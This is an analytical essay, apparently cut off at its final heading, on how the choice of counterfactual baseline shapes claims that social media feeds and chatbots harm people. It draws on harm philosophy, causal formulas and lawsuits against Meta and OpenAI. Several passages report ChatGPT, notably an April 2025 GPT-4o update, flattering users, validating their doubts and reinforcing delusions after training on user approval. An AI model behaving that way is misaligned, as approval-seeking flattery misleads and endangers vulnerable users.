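# Choosing the Counterfactual Baseline When Attributing Harm to an Optimizing AI System

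## What a counterfactual baseline is and why the choice matters

A counterfactual is a description of what would have happened if something had been different. Anyone who says that a product harmed people is using one, usually without stating it, because they mean that those people are worse off than they would have been without the product or with another version of it. The alternative chosen for that comparison is the counterfactual baseline. The choice matters especially for software that selects what people see or read, such as a social media feed or a chatbot, because there are many possible alternatives and the software's makers often answer complaints by saying that users got what they were looking for.

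The dispute over feeds is the older one. Facebook's critics hold that its feed made people angrier and more divided by ranking posts in a way that rewarded outrage. In *You and the Algorithm*, Clegg (2021), then the company's head of global affairs, answered that such accounts treat people as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will". In the fuller text, which SmartCompany republished, Clegg describes ranking as a partnership between people and algorithms, and points out that the feed consists mainly of posts from friends, family and pages the user has chosen.

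A newer version of this dispute concerns chatbots. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports Iowa's allegation that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and pretends to be compassionate while preying on the vulnerable. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' argument that OpenAI engineered the assistant to be agreeable and engaging, and that it reinforces users' delusions. OpenAI pointed to its safeguards and said that, by its count, nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity.

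A lawsuit shows why the comparison is hard to avoid. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* recounts that a man with bipolar disorder shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, which the suit alleges drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. On this account the delusions came first, so he should be compared with how he would have fared if he had typed the same things into a different assistant, told a friend, or kept them to himself, rather than with a healthy man. Those alternatives may well give different answers about how much harm ChatGPT caused.

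### What feeds and assistants optimize

An optimizing system is one trained or tuned to make some measurable quantity, called its objective, as high as possible.

For most feeds the objective is predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, reply, share or linger. Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why. A company may care about revenue, or about whether users come back next month, but neither goal helps software decide which post to put in front of one person at one moment. Clicks and replies give feedback on every post, so engagement stands in for the larger goals. Engagement-based ranking then orders posts by a weighted sum:

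score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reshare × chance of a reshare) + …

The weights can matter a great deal. Narayanan notes that Facebook's 2018 formula counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like. After the company realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020.

An invented example shows how cutting the weight on reshares can change a ranking. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 2% chance of resharing it, while for post B the chances are 40% and 0.5%. If a like is worth 1 and a reshare is worth 30, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.55, so A ranks first. If a reshare is worth 1.5 instead, A scores 0.13 and B scores about 0.41, so B ranks first.

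The user is the same in both calculations. The probabilities describe what the user is likely to do, and the company chooses the weights. Much of the argument between Clegg and the critics is about how far the probabilities and the weights each explain the result. User demand here means what users would seek out or choose without the objective steering them. The probabilities are not a clean measure of it, because the platform estimates them from behaviour on a feed it has already ranked.

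Outsiders rarely see the weights that a feed-ranking system gives to different kinds of engagement. When X, formerly Twitter, published its feed code in January 2026, PPC Land found that the code predicts 15 kinds of engagement, including likes, replies and time spent on a post, as well as negative signals such as blocks and reports. VentureBeat pointed out that X left out the weights.

An assistant acquires its objective in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. Correctness, safety and whether users like the answer all affect the rating.

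In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer account, it was more tentative about the mechanism, saying it believed that several changes, including the thumbs signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

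### Groups, averages and chance

The same person can't both use and not use a system over the same month, so experimenters compare groups. The treatment group gets whatever is being tested, the control group gets the baseline, and the difference between the groups' average outcomes is the average effect.

The comparison works only if the groups are alike at the start. If users choose their own feed, those who pick the ranked one may already be angrier, younger, or online more each day, and the difference in outcomes will reflect those traits as well as the feed. Assigning users to feeds at random removes this problem. Any remaining initial differences between the groups are due to chance, and they tend to shrink as the groups grow.

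Companies constantly run such experiments, called A/B tests, and OpenAI ran one before the GPT-4o launch. It gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their usage. The users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it based on the users' response, and later said this was the wrong decision.

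The episode weakens the defence that people got what they wanted, because by the test's measures they did, and the company still concluded that the model was at fault. One problem was the outcome measure. The model had been trained partly on user approval, so more approval in the test was weak evidence that users were better off. The baseline is also limited, because comparing an update with the model already in use shows only what the update changed and misses any flattery that the two versions share.

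An update can also have a good average effect if it makes one user in a thousand much worse and everyone else slightly more cheerful. This is one reason a lawsuit about a single user needs more evidence than an experiment provides.

Studies of moods and attitudes often report effects in standard deviations (SD), since an anger questionnaire has no natural unit. The SD measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If scores on a 100-point scale have an SD of 20, a feed that raises the average by 2 points has an effect of 0.1 SD. On a bell-shaped distribution, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. This shift is small for one person, but the total effect across hundreds of millions of users may be large.

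### Three claims that people run together

"The feed harmed her" can mean that the product caused the harm, that the product's objective caused it, or that the maker is to blame. These claims need different evidence. A trial in Los Angeles in early 2026 involved all three to some degree. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M. or Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health.

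Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, disputed the claim about the product. He attributed Kaley's distress to family turmoil, abuse and bullying at school. In his opening statement, he invited jurors to imagine her life without Instagram but with everything else the same (Claims Journal, 2026). In closing, he asked, "If you took Instagram away, would anything be different?", according to Courthouse News' *Landmark social media addiction trial heads to jury*. This counterfactual removes the whole product. Randomization can keep everything else approximately the same across large groups, but jurors had to imagine it for Kaley.

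A claim about the objective requires a narrower comparison, in which Instagram still exists but ranks posts by some other rule. Judge Carolyn Kuhl partly narrowed the comparison. Courthouse News reports that she ruled the companies could not be liable for the bullying Kaley suffered online, because it was third-party content, but could be liable for their algorithms and for features such as notifications, infinite scroll, autoplay and beauty filters. Ranking is only one of these, and an engineer could remove infinite scroll without changing the objective. Evidence that Instagram's design hurt someone therefore doesn't by itself show that the objective caused the harm.

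Blame also depends on what the maker knew and what a careful maker would have done. Jurors completing the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) had to decide whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram and, separately, whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also had to decide whether Meta knew or should have known of the danger to minors and whether it gave adequate warning. The jury found against Meta on every question, but no question singled out the ranking objective. The jurors therefore did not have to decide whether engagement-based ranking harms teenagers, and their verdict is not proof that it does.

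The jury also found against Google, which owns YouTube, awarding $3 million in damages and recommending $3 million more in punitive damages. Meta appealed in July 2026, after Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) quotes the company's position that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", which is a claim about teenagers in general, although the jury was ruling on one teenager.

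Any one of the three claims can be true when another is false. A feed might leave most users better off than they would be with no feed, but worse off than they would be with the same feed and a different objective. A teenager whose classmates torment her in a group chat may suffer from the product whatever the ranking rule is. OpenAI's decision to launch despite its testers' doubts is relevant to blame, but not to how much the update changed anyone's beliefs.

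Users and an algorithm can cause harm jointly, so responsibility need not be a fixed quantity divided between them. Narayanan criticizes the idea that either people on Twitter are too negative or Twitter's algorithm rewards negativity. In his view, many such patterns come from the two interacting. If a hostile post spreads widely only when somebody wants to read it and the ranking also favours it, removing either condition would stop most of the spread, and the two "shares" would add up to far more than 100%. One can still ask what would change if the users stayed the same and the objective were different, and that question has an answer, but the answer does not divide responsibility into percentages.

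### One feed and four baselines

An invented example shows how much the estimate of harm depends on the baseline. Suppose a feed that ranks posts by engagement shows its users 20 hostile posts in every 100, and researchers know the corresponding figure for four alternatives. One is a reverse-chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts, newest first. Another follows users' stated preferences, meaning what they say they want when asked.

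| Baseline | Hostile posts per 100 | Excess in the actual feed | Question that the excess answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous version of the feed | 19 | 1 | Did the latest update make things worse? |
| Reverse-chronological feed | 12 | 8 | What does ranking add, compared with listing followed accounts by time? |
| Feed built from stated preferences | 9 | 11 | How far is the feed from what users say they want? |
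| No platform | 0 | 20 | How many hostile posts reach users through this product at all? |

A company spokesman could truthfully say that the latest update added one hostile post per 100, while a critic could truthfully say that the platform delivers 20. Both claims fit the facts in the table, but they use different baselines. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, ask "amplified relative to what?" They suggest replacing vague claims of amplification with statements that name both systems being compared. In this example, hostile posts have 67% greater reach in the actual feed than in the chronological one, 122% greater than in the stated-preference feed and 5% greater than in the previous version. No percentage can be calculated for the comparison with no platform, because that baseline is zero.

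None of the four rows is a neutral baseline. Stray and colleagues observe that the chronological feed favours accounts that post often and has no defence against spam, so its 12 hostile posts partly reflect who posts most. If a company compared each version only with the previous one, it could go from 9 hostile posts to 20 in eleven updates without ever recording an excess above 1. The zero for no platform covers only this feed, and people without it might read hostile posts elsewhere. The table measures exposure rather than harm, and experiments would be needed to find out whether eight extra hostile posts make anyone angrier.

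To attribute harm to an objective, an analyst therefore first states the claim precisely enough to show which alternative it needs, then chooses that alternative and defends the choice. The analyst next measures the difference and checks whether the system has already altered the people or content used as the comparison. It makes sense to move from an average across many users to what happened to one of them only after these steps.

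## Stating the harm claim: worse off than under which alternative

Most philosophers who write about harm start from the counterfactual comparative account. *Harm* (Hanna 2015) gives its usual form, in which an event harms someone overall if they would have been better off had it not occurred.

Comparing people with how they were before is an easy mistake to make when judging harm. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, recounts a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross in which a terminally ill patient is in growing pain, and a doctor gives a treatment that also hurts, though less than the untreated illness would have. The patient feels worse after the treatment than before it, yet the doctor has plainly helped. Similarly, if a user's mood worsens during a year on an app, it may have been worsening already.

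The harder problem is the phrase "had the event not occurred", because it does not specify what would have happened instead. Hanna quotes two cases from the philosopher Ben Bradley that depend on which alternative is meant.

In the first case, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him. Bradley thinks Batman merely failed to benefit him. This is the omission problem. It also arises when a user describes a delusion and an assistant changes the subject. The user might have been better off if the assistant had argued with him, but it is unclear whether that makes the assistant's reply harmful.

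In the second case, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died either way, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced.

Bradley considered both problems so serious that he proposed giving up the concept of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes his description of harm as a "Frankensteinian jumble". *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* (Immerman) quotes his advice to "avoid appealing to the notion of harm at all in our moral theorizing".

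### Repairs that change the alternative

Hanna thinks the account survives. He separates harm in some respect from harm overall, so the heart attack harms Batman in one respect (it kills him) without leaving him worse off overall. That is plausible for Batman, but it doesn't help with another of Norcross's cases. Bobby Knight, a basketball coach, chokes a philosopher, but would have dismembered the philosopher if he hadn't been taking anger-management classes. If we compare the choking with what Knight would otherwise have done, it was a benefit.

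By the same reasoning, a company that had been about to launch an even more flattering chatbot could describe the one it did launch as a kindness to users. What the company would otherwise have launched is a bad baseline, because it improves a firm's record whenever the firm's discarded plans get worse.

Hanna would compare the choking with Knight not trying to hurt anyone. Immerman prefers a simpler rule, that you harm people if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing. But "doing nothing" could mean staying still or not being there at all. Norcross (2025) illustrates the difference in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* with a control panel of 100 buttons. Button 0 spares a victim all pain, button 99 causes almost the maximum, and if nobody presses anything the victim gets the maximum. A visitor presses 99. The victim would have suffered slightly more if she had stood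 still, so by that comparison she helped. But suppose that, if she had never come, a bystander would have taken her place and pressed 0. Then she did terrible harm compared with her absence.

Both versions of "nothing" are possible for a feed, since the company could switch off its ranking or there could be no app. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, a reply to Immerman, argues that his rule fails when someone performs several actions at once. An app does this all day, as it ranks posts, sends notifications and suggests accounts.

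Norcross would let the conversational context determine the relevant alternative. In his view, the basic facts are all comparative, in that an act leaves someone worse off than one alternative and better off than another. He argues that once we know what every button does, we learn nothing more about the morality of the choice by calling it harmful or beneficial. Eggleston objects that people need definite answers about who harmed whom, for example in tort law. For attributing harm to a feed or an assistant, Norcross's comparative form is safer, and a court or regulator can then argue about which comparison its rules require.

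### A formula with the alternative written in

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the counterfactual comparative account into a formula that forces its user to name the alternative.

The analysis begins with a structural causal model, which is a list of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from its direct causes and an unobserved noise term. The simplest version has a context x (such as the user's history), an action a and an outcome y. The noise stands for everything else about the person that affects the outcome. Holding the noise fixed and changing the action gives the outcome the same person would have had under the new action.

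The harm claim also requires a utility function, U, which scores how good each result is for the user, regardless of the system's own objective.

Last comes the default action, written ā, with which the formula compares the actual one. The harm done by action a, given that outcome y followed, is

harm = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here y′ is an outcome the person might have had under the default action, and P(y′ | a, x, y) is its probability given what actually happened to them. The bracket measures how much better off the person would have been with y′. If the default would have been worse for them, the max replaces the negative number with zero, so one person's gain can't cancel another's loss. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

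Averaging over everything that might follow the action gives its expected harm, E[h], and expected benefit, E[b]. Richens and colleagues prove that

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b] − E[h]

For any single person, the benefit term minus the harm term equals the difference between the two utilities, and averaging keeps the equality. The average effect of the action, which a randomized experiment can estimate, is therefore the average benefit minus the average harm.

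### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover unaided. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% survive. The default is no treatment, and survival counts as 1 and death as 0. In the model, the allergy is independent of whether a patient would have recovered unaided.

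| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live with or without it | 50 | 40 |
| Live only because of it | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of it | 0 | 10 |
| Die with or without it | 20 | 10 |
| Total alive after treatment | 80 | 80 |

Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, while treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Both therefore raise survival by 0.3 over no treatment, and a trial that compared only survival rates would not distinguish them.

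The average effect can be zero even when some people are harmed. Suppose an assistant talks 30 of its 1,000 users out of a false belief and talks 30 others into it. The number of believers hasn't changed, but 3% of users are worse off. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that an action can do better on average and still harm a large share of people if its effects vary enough from person to person.

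Systems that maximize an average may run into this more often. Richens and colleagues fitted a model to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, and used a zero dose as the default. In the model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the average improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

Trial data alone don't determine these harm figures. In the example of the two treatments, survival rates of 50% without treatment and 80% with it are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 20 patients per 100 dying because of the drug. The figure for treatment 1 is zero because the example stipulates that it never hurts anyone, and the figure for treatment 2 is 0.1 because the example assumes independence. The same limitation applies to the probability of necessity, the chance that an outcome that occurred would not have occurred without the suspected cause.

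Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a further objection about comparing more than two options. They imagine tuberculosis patients whose outcomes rank from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

- Without treatment, one sixth of patients end at 1 and five sixths at 4.
- On strong antibiotics, half end at 2 and half at 5.
- On weak antibiotics, five sixths end at 3 and one sixth at 6.

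The average rank is 3.5 in all three cases. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would therefore accept both changes. But at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing.

The same rule, applied to a company's updates, could leave most users worse off than they would have been with the original product.

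Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which always rank the options consistently. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) adds that policies chosen to limit counterfactual harm will in general let more people die than policies chosen for their average results. Both are good reasons not to choose medicines by counting harms alone, but they are weaker reasons against using the formula to describe what a system has already done, because treatment 2 still killed ten patients even though it saved an extra ten.

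### Causing an outcome below the default

The table contains a preemption case. Treatment 2 kills 20 of every 100 patients, but the formula counts only 10 of them as harmed, because the disease would have killed the other 10 anyway. Beckers and colleagues think a definition should be able to count all 20 as harmed.

They begin with causation, which they treat as contrastive, meaning that taking one action rather than a stated alternative causes one outcome rather than another. Under the ordinary legal test, an action is a cause if the outcome would not have happened "but for" that action. Their definition relaxes this test and has three conditions.

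- AC1: the action and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2: if the alternative had replaced the action, the other outcome would have followed, provided that certain other facts stay as they actually were. The analyst may choose which facts to hold fixed, including none.
- AC3: the cause contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it would meet the other conditions.

Harm then also requires that the person's actual outcome be worse than a default utility, a level of welfare used as the standard (H1), and that the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one (H2). Beckers and colleagues call the harm "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have left the person even worse off (H3).

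In the heart attack case, the cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if the default is being alive.

In their other examples, whether the system caused harm depends largely on the choice of default utility. In one, an automated system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that a human reader would probably have caught it. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy and that the death should be compared only with what could have happened under that policy. The family thinks the relevant comparison is with a patient who had the operation and lived.

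The two sides accept the same facts and the same prediction, so more medical evidence would not settle the dispute. Beckers and colleagues treat it as a disagreement about the default. If the default is the life this patient would have had after a correct reading, the death is worse than the default. If the default is whatever the best policy delivers, including occasional misses, the hospital can deny that H1 holds. A chatbot company makes the same kind of argument as the hospital when it answers one user's complaint with figures about how most users fare.

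People can also disagree about which alternatives were available. In another example, a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer considers two options, swerving or doing nothing, and concludes that the car harmed Bob but not strictly. Bob adds a third, alerting him so that he could steer clear. If he could have steered clear, the harm was strict. For a feed, the corresponding question is whether the company could have ranked posts by some other rule.

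### "They would have found it anyway"

When a company says that users would have found the same material without its feed, it is making a claim about preemption. In a hypothetical case, a woman reads in her feed that a common medicine is poisonous, believes it and stops taking hers. If the feed had not shown her the post, she would have searched for the medicine that evening, found the same false claim and stopped anyway.

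Simple but-for reasoning favors the company. She would have stopped taking the medicine even without the post, so by this reasoning the post made no difference and did no harm.

Under the contrastive definition, the verdict is different. She never read the claim through a search, because she had already read it in the feed. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the post, she keeps taking her medicine, so the post caused her to stop. If the default is that she keeps taking a medicine she needs, the post harmed her. The harm is strict because the alternative would have been no worse.

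Richens and colleagues can reproduce both answers. Their main formula gives the total harm, which is zero here. A second version gives the direct harm, which leaves out the post's effect on whether she searches and equals the full loss from stopping. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets analysts pick whichever causal paths suit them. Richens and colleagues reply that the two numbers are answers to different questions, and that the contrastive definition implies harm where there was none.

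In one example, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. A second sharpshooter stayed idle but would have killed the soldier if the officer had attempted a rescue. If we hold the second sharpshooter's inaction fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so under the contrastive definition the officer harmed the soldier, even though nothing the officer could have done would have saved him.

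The total is the right number for working out how much harm an objective adds. If changing the ranking would not have kept the woman on her medicine, her case should not count toward that total. The contrastive definition matters more when someone must be held responsible for one person's injury, because a robber has a poor excuse in saying that someone else would have robbed the victim anyway.

The total misses harm when several systems do the same thing. If two apps would each have shown her the post, each company can say that she would have seen it on the other app anyway, and both will measure zero harm. Hanna, drawing on work by the philosopher Neil Feit, suggests treating such events as a group that does harm together. The matching baseline is one in which neither app promotes the post.

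How far "anyway" is true depends on several facts. The first is how likely the other route was to work at every step. If 80 of 100 such readers would have searched, and three quarters of those would have found the claim and believed it, then 60 would have stopped without the post, and the post made the difference for the other 40.

Timing and duration matter too. A woman who would otherwise have stopped a month later, or for a week instead of a year, has lost something even under but-for reasoning, and the formula includes that difference.

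It also matters whether she actually searched. If she read the claim in both places and either would have been enough, there was no preemption. Removing the post alone changes nothing, even with the search held fixed, and under AC3 the cause is the two readings together. Browsing records could distinguish this case from the first, but they can't show what she would have done had the evening gone differently. Estimating that requires experiments or comparable users.

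Finally, if she would have searched because months of posts about dangerous drugs had made her suspicious, the feed helped create the demand that the company now cites in its defence.

### Where the default comes from

Neither theory specifies which default to use. Richens and colleagues say they have no general method for choosing one, and Beckers and colleagues decline to offer one. A later paper, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), defines the expected harm of an AI agent's decision but also takes the baseline decision as given.

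Examples from both papers show what kind of reason can support a choice of default. Robin has no claim to Batman's golf clubs, so the sensible default is that he doesn't get them. A customer who has paid for clubs in advance does have a claim to them, and a clerk who withholds them harms him. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a waiter, who can reasonably expect a tip in the United States but not in much of Europe. What someone is owed or can fairly expect thus helps set the default, so the answer for the assistant that changed the subject depends on whether users are owed a correction.

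Standard practice is a risky default because it can hide harm that the practice itself causes. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the calculated harm is zero because the doctor did exactly that. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison, not a moral endorsement, and that an analyst who wants to know what the drug did should compare it with no drug. The same problem arises with feeds. If every large platform ranks by engagement and an analyst takes industry practice as the default, the analysis can't find engagement-based ranking harmful, whatever it does to people.

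If the default is too generous, too much counts as harm. A companion definition from Beckers and colleagues compares each patient's outcome with the best alternative for that patient. Richens and colleagues point out that under this definition even treatment 1 does harm, because some of the patients who die on it would have survived on treatment 2. Similarly, almost any assistant would count as harming almost everyone if its replies were compared with the best possible reply to every message.

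In practice, a harm claim should state the alternative it assumes. For example, "The feed harmed her" can be rewritten as "The feed ranked posts by predicted engagement instead of by time, which made her more likely to stop taking her medicine, even allowing for what she would have found by searching." This version specifies the action, the default, the outcome, and how the claim accounts for other ways she could have found similar content. The company can dispute any of these, and an experiment on many similar users could test the prediction behind the claim.

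## The candidate baselines and what each charges to the system

Every baseline keeps some features of the actual situation and changes others. The analyst attributes any difference in outcomes to the features that changed, so the comparison can't reveal harm from features that stayed the same. For example, if the baseline changes only a feed's ranking rule, both situations include infinite scroll, and the comparison can't show whether infinite scroll hurts anyone.

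Most disputes about feeds and assistants involve one of six alternatives.

| Baseline | Held fixed | Charged to the system | Decision it serves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No system at all | The person and the rest of the world, including rival products | The whole product, including what other users post on it | Ban it or set an age limit |
| Previous version | Everything the update left alone | The latest change | Roll back |
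| Simple rule (newest first, most popular, random) | The posts available and, usually, the accounts each user follows | Everything the ranking does, good and bad | Require an unpersonalized feed |
| Same system, different objective | Users, posts, personal data and ranking software | The choice of objective | Redesign |
| What users would pick for themselves | The material on offer | The gap between what users get and what they would choose | Redesign, or give users more control |
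| A human doing the same job | The task and what the person needs | Whatever the system does worse than the human | Use the system in place of people, or compensate for poor work |

### Removing the system or its latest change

Comparison with no system suits a decision about whether to ban a product, because a ban removes the good parts along with the bad. Critics misuse this baseline when they blame the ranking for every harm that would disappear without the system. In *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021), Keller, a former lawyer for Google, points out that people forwarded dubious political emails in the 1990s and that electoral disinformation spreads on WhatsApp, which has no ads and does not rank messages. Removing WhatsApp would stop people forwarding rumours there, but engagement-based ranking does not cause that forwarding.

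The comparison can also mislead if it removes the product for only one person. A teenager who quits an app alone may lose touch with the classmates who stay on it. If the app were banned, her classmates would be off it too, and her life might be quite different.

For a rollback decision, such as the one OpenAI faced with its GPT-4o update, the natural baseline is the previous version, which the company can restore. This comparison can't detect harm that both versions do, so a company misuses it by presenting a clean result as proof that the product is safe. The company may also be able to choose which earlier version to test against, and a bad one makes almost any update look good.

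### Simple rules and different objectives

Researchers who study feeds often use reverse-chronological order as the baseline. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's ranked For You feed with its reverse-chronological Following feed. A score of 0% means a kind of content is equally common in both, and a positive score means the ranked feed shows more of it. The audit averages within each account before averaging across accounts, so accounts active for more days don't get more weight.

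Such a comparison attributes to the ranking everything it does, including keeping out spam. The result also depends on what "chronological" means. Stray and colleagues note that the designer of a chronological Facebook feed would have to decide whether to include posts from groups the user has joined, or posts that friends have commented on. Keller asks what should happen when 50 people you follow all retweet the same post. Showing it 50 times would be unbearable, but showing it once departs from strict time order. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new item would be useless.

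Sorting by popularity does not depend on who the user is, but it still rewards engagement. A personalized engagement-based ranking and a list of the most-viewed posts both favour whatever attracts clicks, so comparing them mostly shows the effect of personalization and can hide the harm that comes from rewarding clicks.

Random order has the opposite fault. A football fan's ranked feed will contain far more football than a random selection of posts, and an analyst who stops at that comparison attributes the effect of the fan's own interest in football to the system.

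These simple rules are most useful to legislators considering requiring one. California's SB 976, for instance, forbids platforms from showing personalized feeds to known minors without a parent's consent. Judging that law requires knowing how minors would fare with an unpersonalized feed.

To attribute harm to the objective alone, the analyst has to keep personalization and change only what the system is trained or tuned to increase, as Facebook did in part when it cut the weight on reshares. This is difficult because a platform contains many models. *The Myth of "The Algorithm"* (Lum and Lazovich, 2023) explains that a lightweight model or set of rules usually selects candidate posts first, and a more compute-intensive model then ranks them. Other models suggest accounts to follow, order search results and score posts for toxicity, while hand-written rules stop the feed from becoming repetitive.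 All of these affect what people see, so Lum and Lazovich conclude that "the algorithm" is the entire system.

Suppose a company changes the objective of its main feed but still suggests accounts based on how much engagement they are likely to produce. The comparison will miss any effects of optimizing those suggestions for engagement. An analyst should therefore say which models changed.

People can also misuse the choice of alternative objective. A company can test an alternative that barely differs from its own objective and report that objectives don't matter. Critics can assume that a system built to maximize "wellbeing" would succeed, although nobody has shown that it would.

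### What users would pick and what a human would do

When a company says that users got what they were looking for, it is comparing its product with what they would have picked for themselves. The result depends on how one measures demand. Suppose a woman clicks on eight hostile posts a day but says in a survey that she wants two. The gap between what she gets and what she wants is zero if clicks measure demand and six posts a day if her survey answer does.

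Companies have an obvious reason to prefer clicks, and critics have one to prefer surveys. Keller thinks clicks show "a real demand for junk", like that of shoppers who pick up gossip magazines at the checkout, but that many users would choose differently if they stopped to think. Users may also not read the "staid or highbrow fare" that Keller says they claim to want, even when they get it. Neither measure is obviously right, so an analyst who has both should report both.

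The feed may also have changed what she wants. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) distinguishes the preferences a user has developed under one system from those she would have had if another had been running since her first visit. Her history doesn't directly show the second set, so the paper proposes estimating what she was like at the start from her early and later behaviour, and then predicting how the other system would have changed her.

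A comparison with a human is most useful when an organization is deciding whether software should do a job that people now do. The family of the patient whose brain tumour was missed made a similar comparison when they said a human reader would probably have caught it. The choice of human can easily bias the result. A company may compare its chatbot with a careless friend, while a critic may compare it with an excellent therapist who is free at three in the morning, when many users would have had nobody to talk to.

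Comparing the system with a person also gives little information about the objective, because people and software differ in many other ways. A tabloid editor wants to sell papers, so a feed that does no worse than the editor may share the same fault.

### Relative algorithmic amplification

*Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) gives the fullest instructions for turning a comparison between feeds into a number, and sets five requirements for a measure of amplification.

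1. It defines the content. The amount of "fake news" on a platform varies greatly with the definition, so researchers should publish the instructions they gave to human raters, or the accuracy of any software that did the sorting.
2. It names the baseline algorithm. Stray and colleagues think that comparing more than two algorithms is probably more useful.
3. It counts impressions, meaning the number of times people saw the content. Likes and shares depend more on the users.
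4. It separates the effect of the algorithm from that of human behaviour.
5. It states the period it covers, because people take time to adjust to a new algorithm. In some experiments this took three to six months.

Relative algorithmic amplification is the change in what a platform distributes under one algorithm compared with another, with user behaviour held constant. If user behaviour also changed, one could not tell whether a political party's posts reach more people because the algorithm favours the party or because people engage more with its posts.

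Stray and colleagues draw two diagrams. In the first, the algorithm and user behaviour both affect impressions (what people see), with no other connections, so a researcher could try different algorithms and observe how impressions change. They consider this too simple and offer a more realistic diagram with three closed loops. In that diagram, changing the algorithm also changes user behaviour, because users work out how the algorithm operates and because what they see can alter what they want.

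If the realistic diagram is right, nobody can switch a live platform's algorithm and keep user behaviour constant for long. The clause is also in tension with the fifth requirement, since the reason for stating a period is that behaviour changes during it.

Suppose a platform changes its objective, and hostile posts immediately fall from 20 in every 100 to 15. Over the next six months, people who wrote hostile posts for attention find that it no longer works and write fewer of them, and the figure falls to 12. The old objective added five hostile posts per 100 if behaviour is held constant, but eight once people have adapted. An analyst who reports only the first number attributes the other three posts to the users, who wrote them because the objective rewarded them for it.

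Adaptation can also shrink an effect. Stray and colleagues report that when Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers posted more sensational stories about crime.

Which of the two numbers a researcher gets depends largely on the method of measurement. Stray and colleagues suggest, among other methods, having participants follow a script, such as always clicking on the third recommended video. This keeps behaviour constant and gives something like the five. Stray and colleagues also suggest A/B tests, which let people react, so the result of a long test should move towards the eight. It may not reach the eight, because users in the two groups still interact with each other.

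*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes a more realistic script. Several bots watch the same sequence of videos, so YouTube should treat them alike. One then continues to copy a real user while the others choose from the recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference between what the copying bot and the others watch is the contribution of the user's own choices. A bot's tastes never change, so this design also leaves out YouTube's effect on people's preferences.

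Both numbers are legitimate. The five measures what the ranking does with people as they are, which an engineer may need to know. The eight is usually better for a harm claim, because people use a feed for years and its effect on what they write and want is part of what it does to them.

### The argument over neutrality

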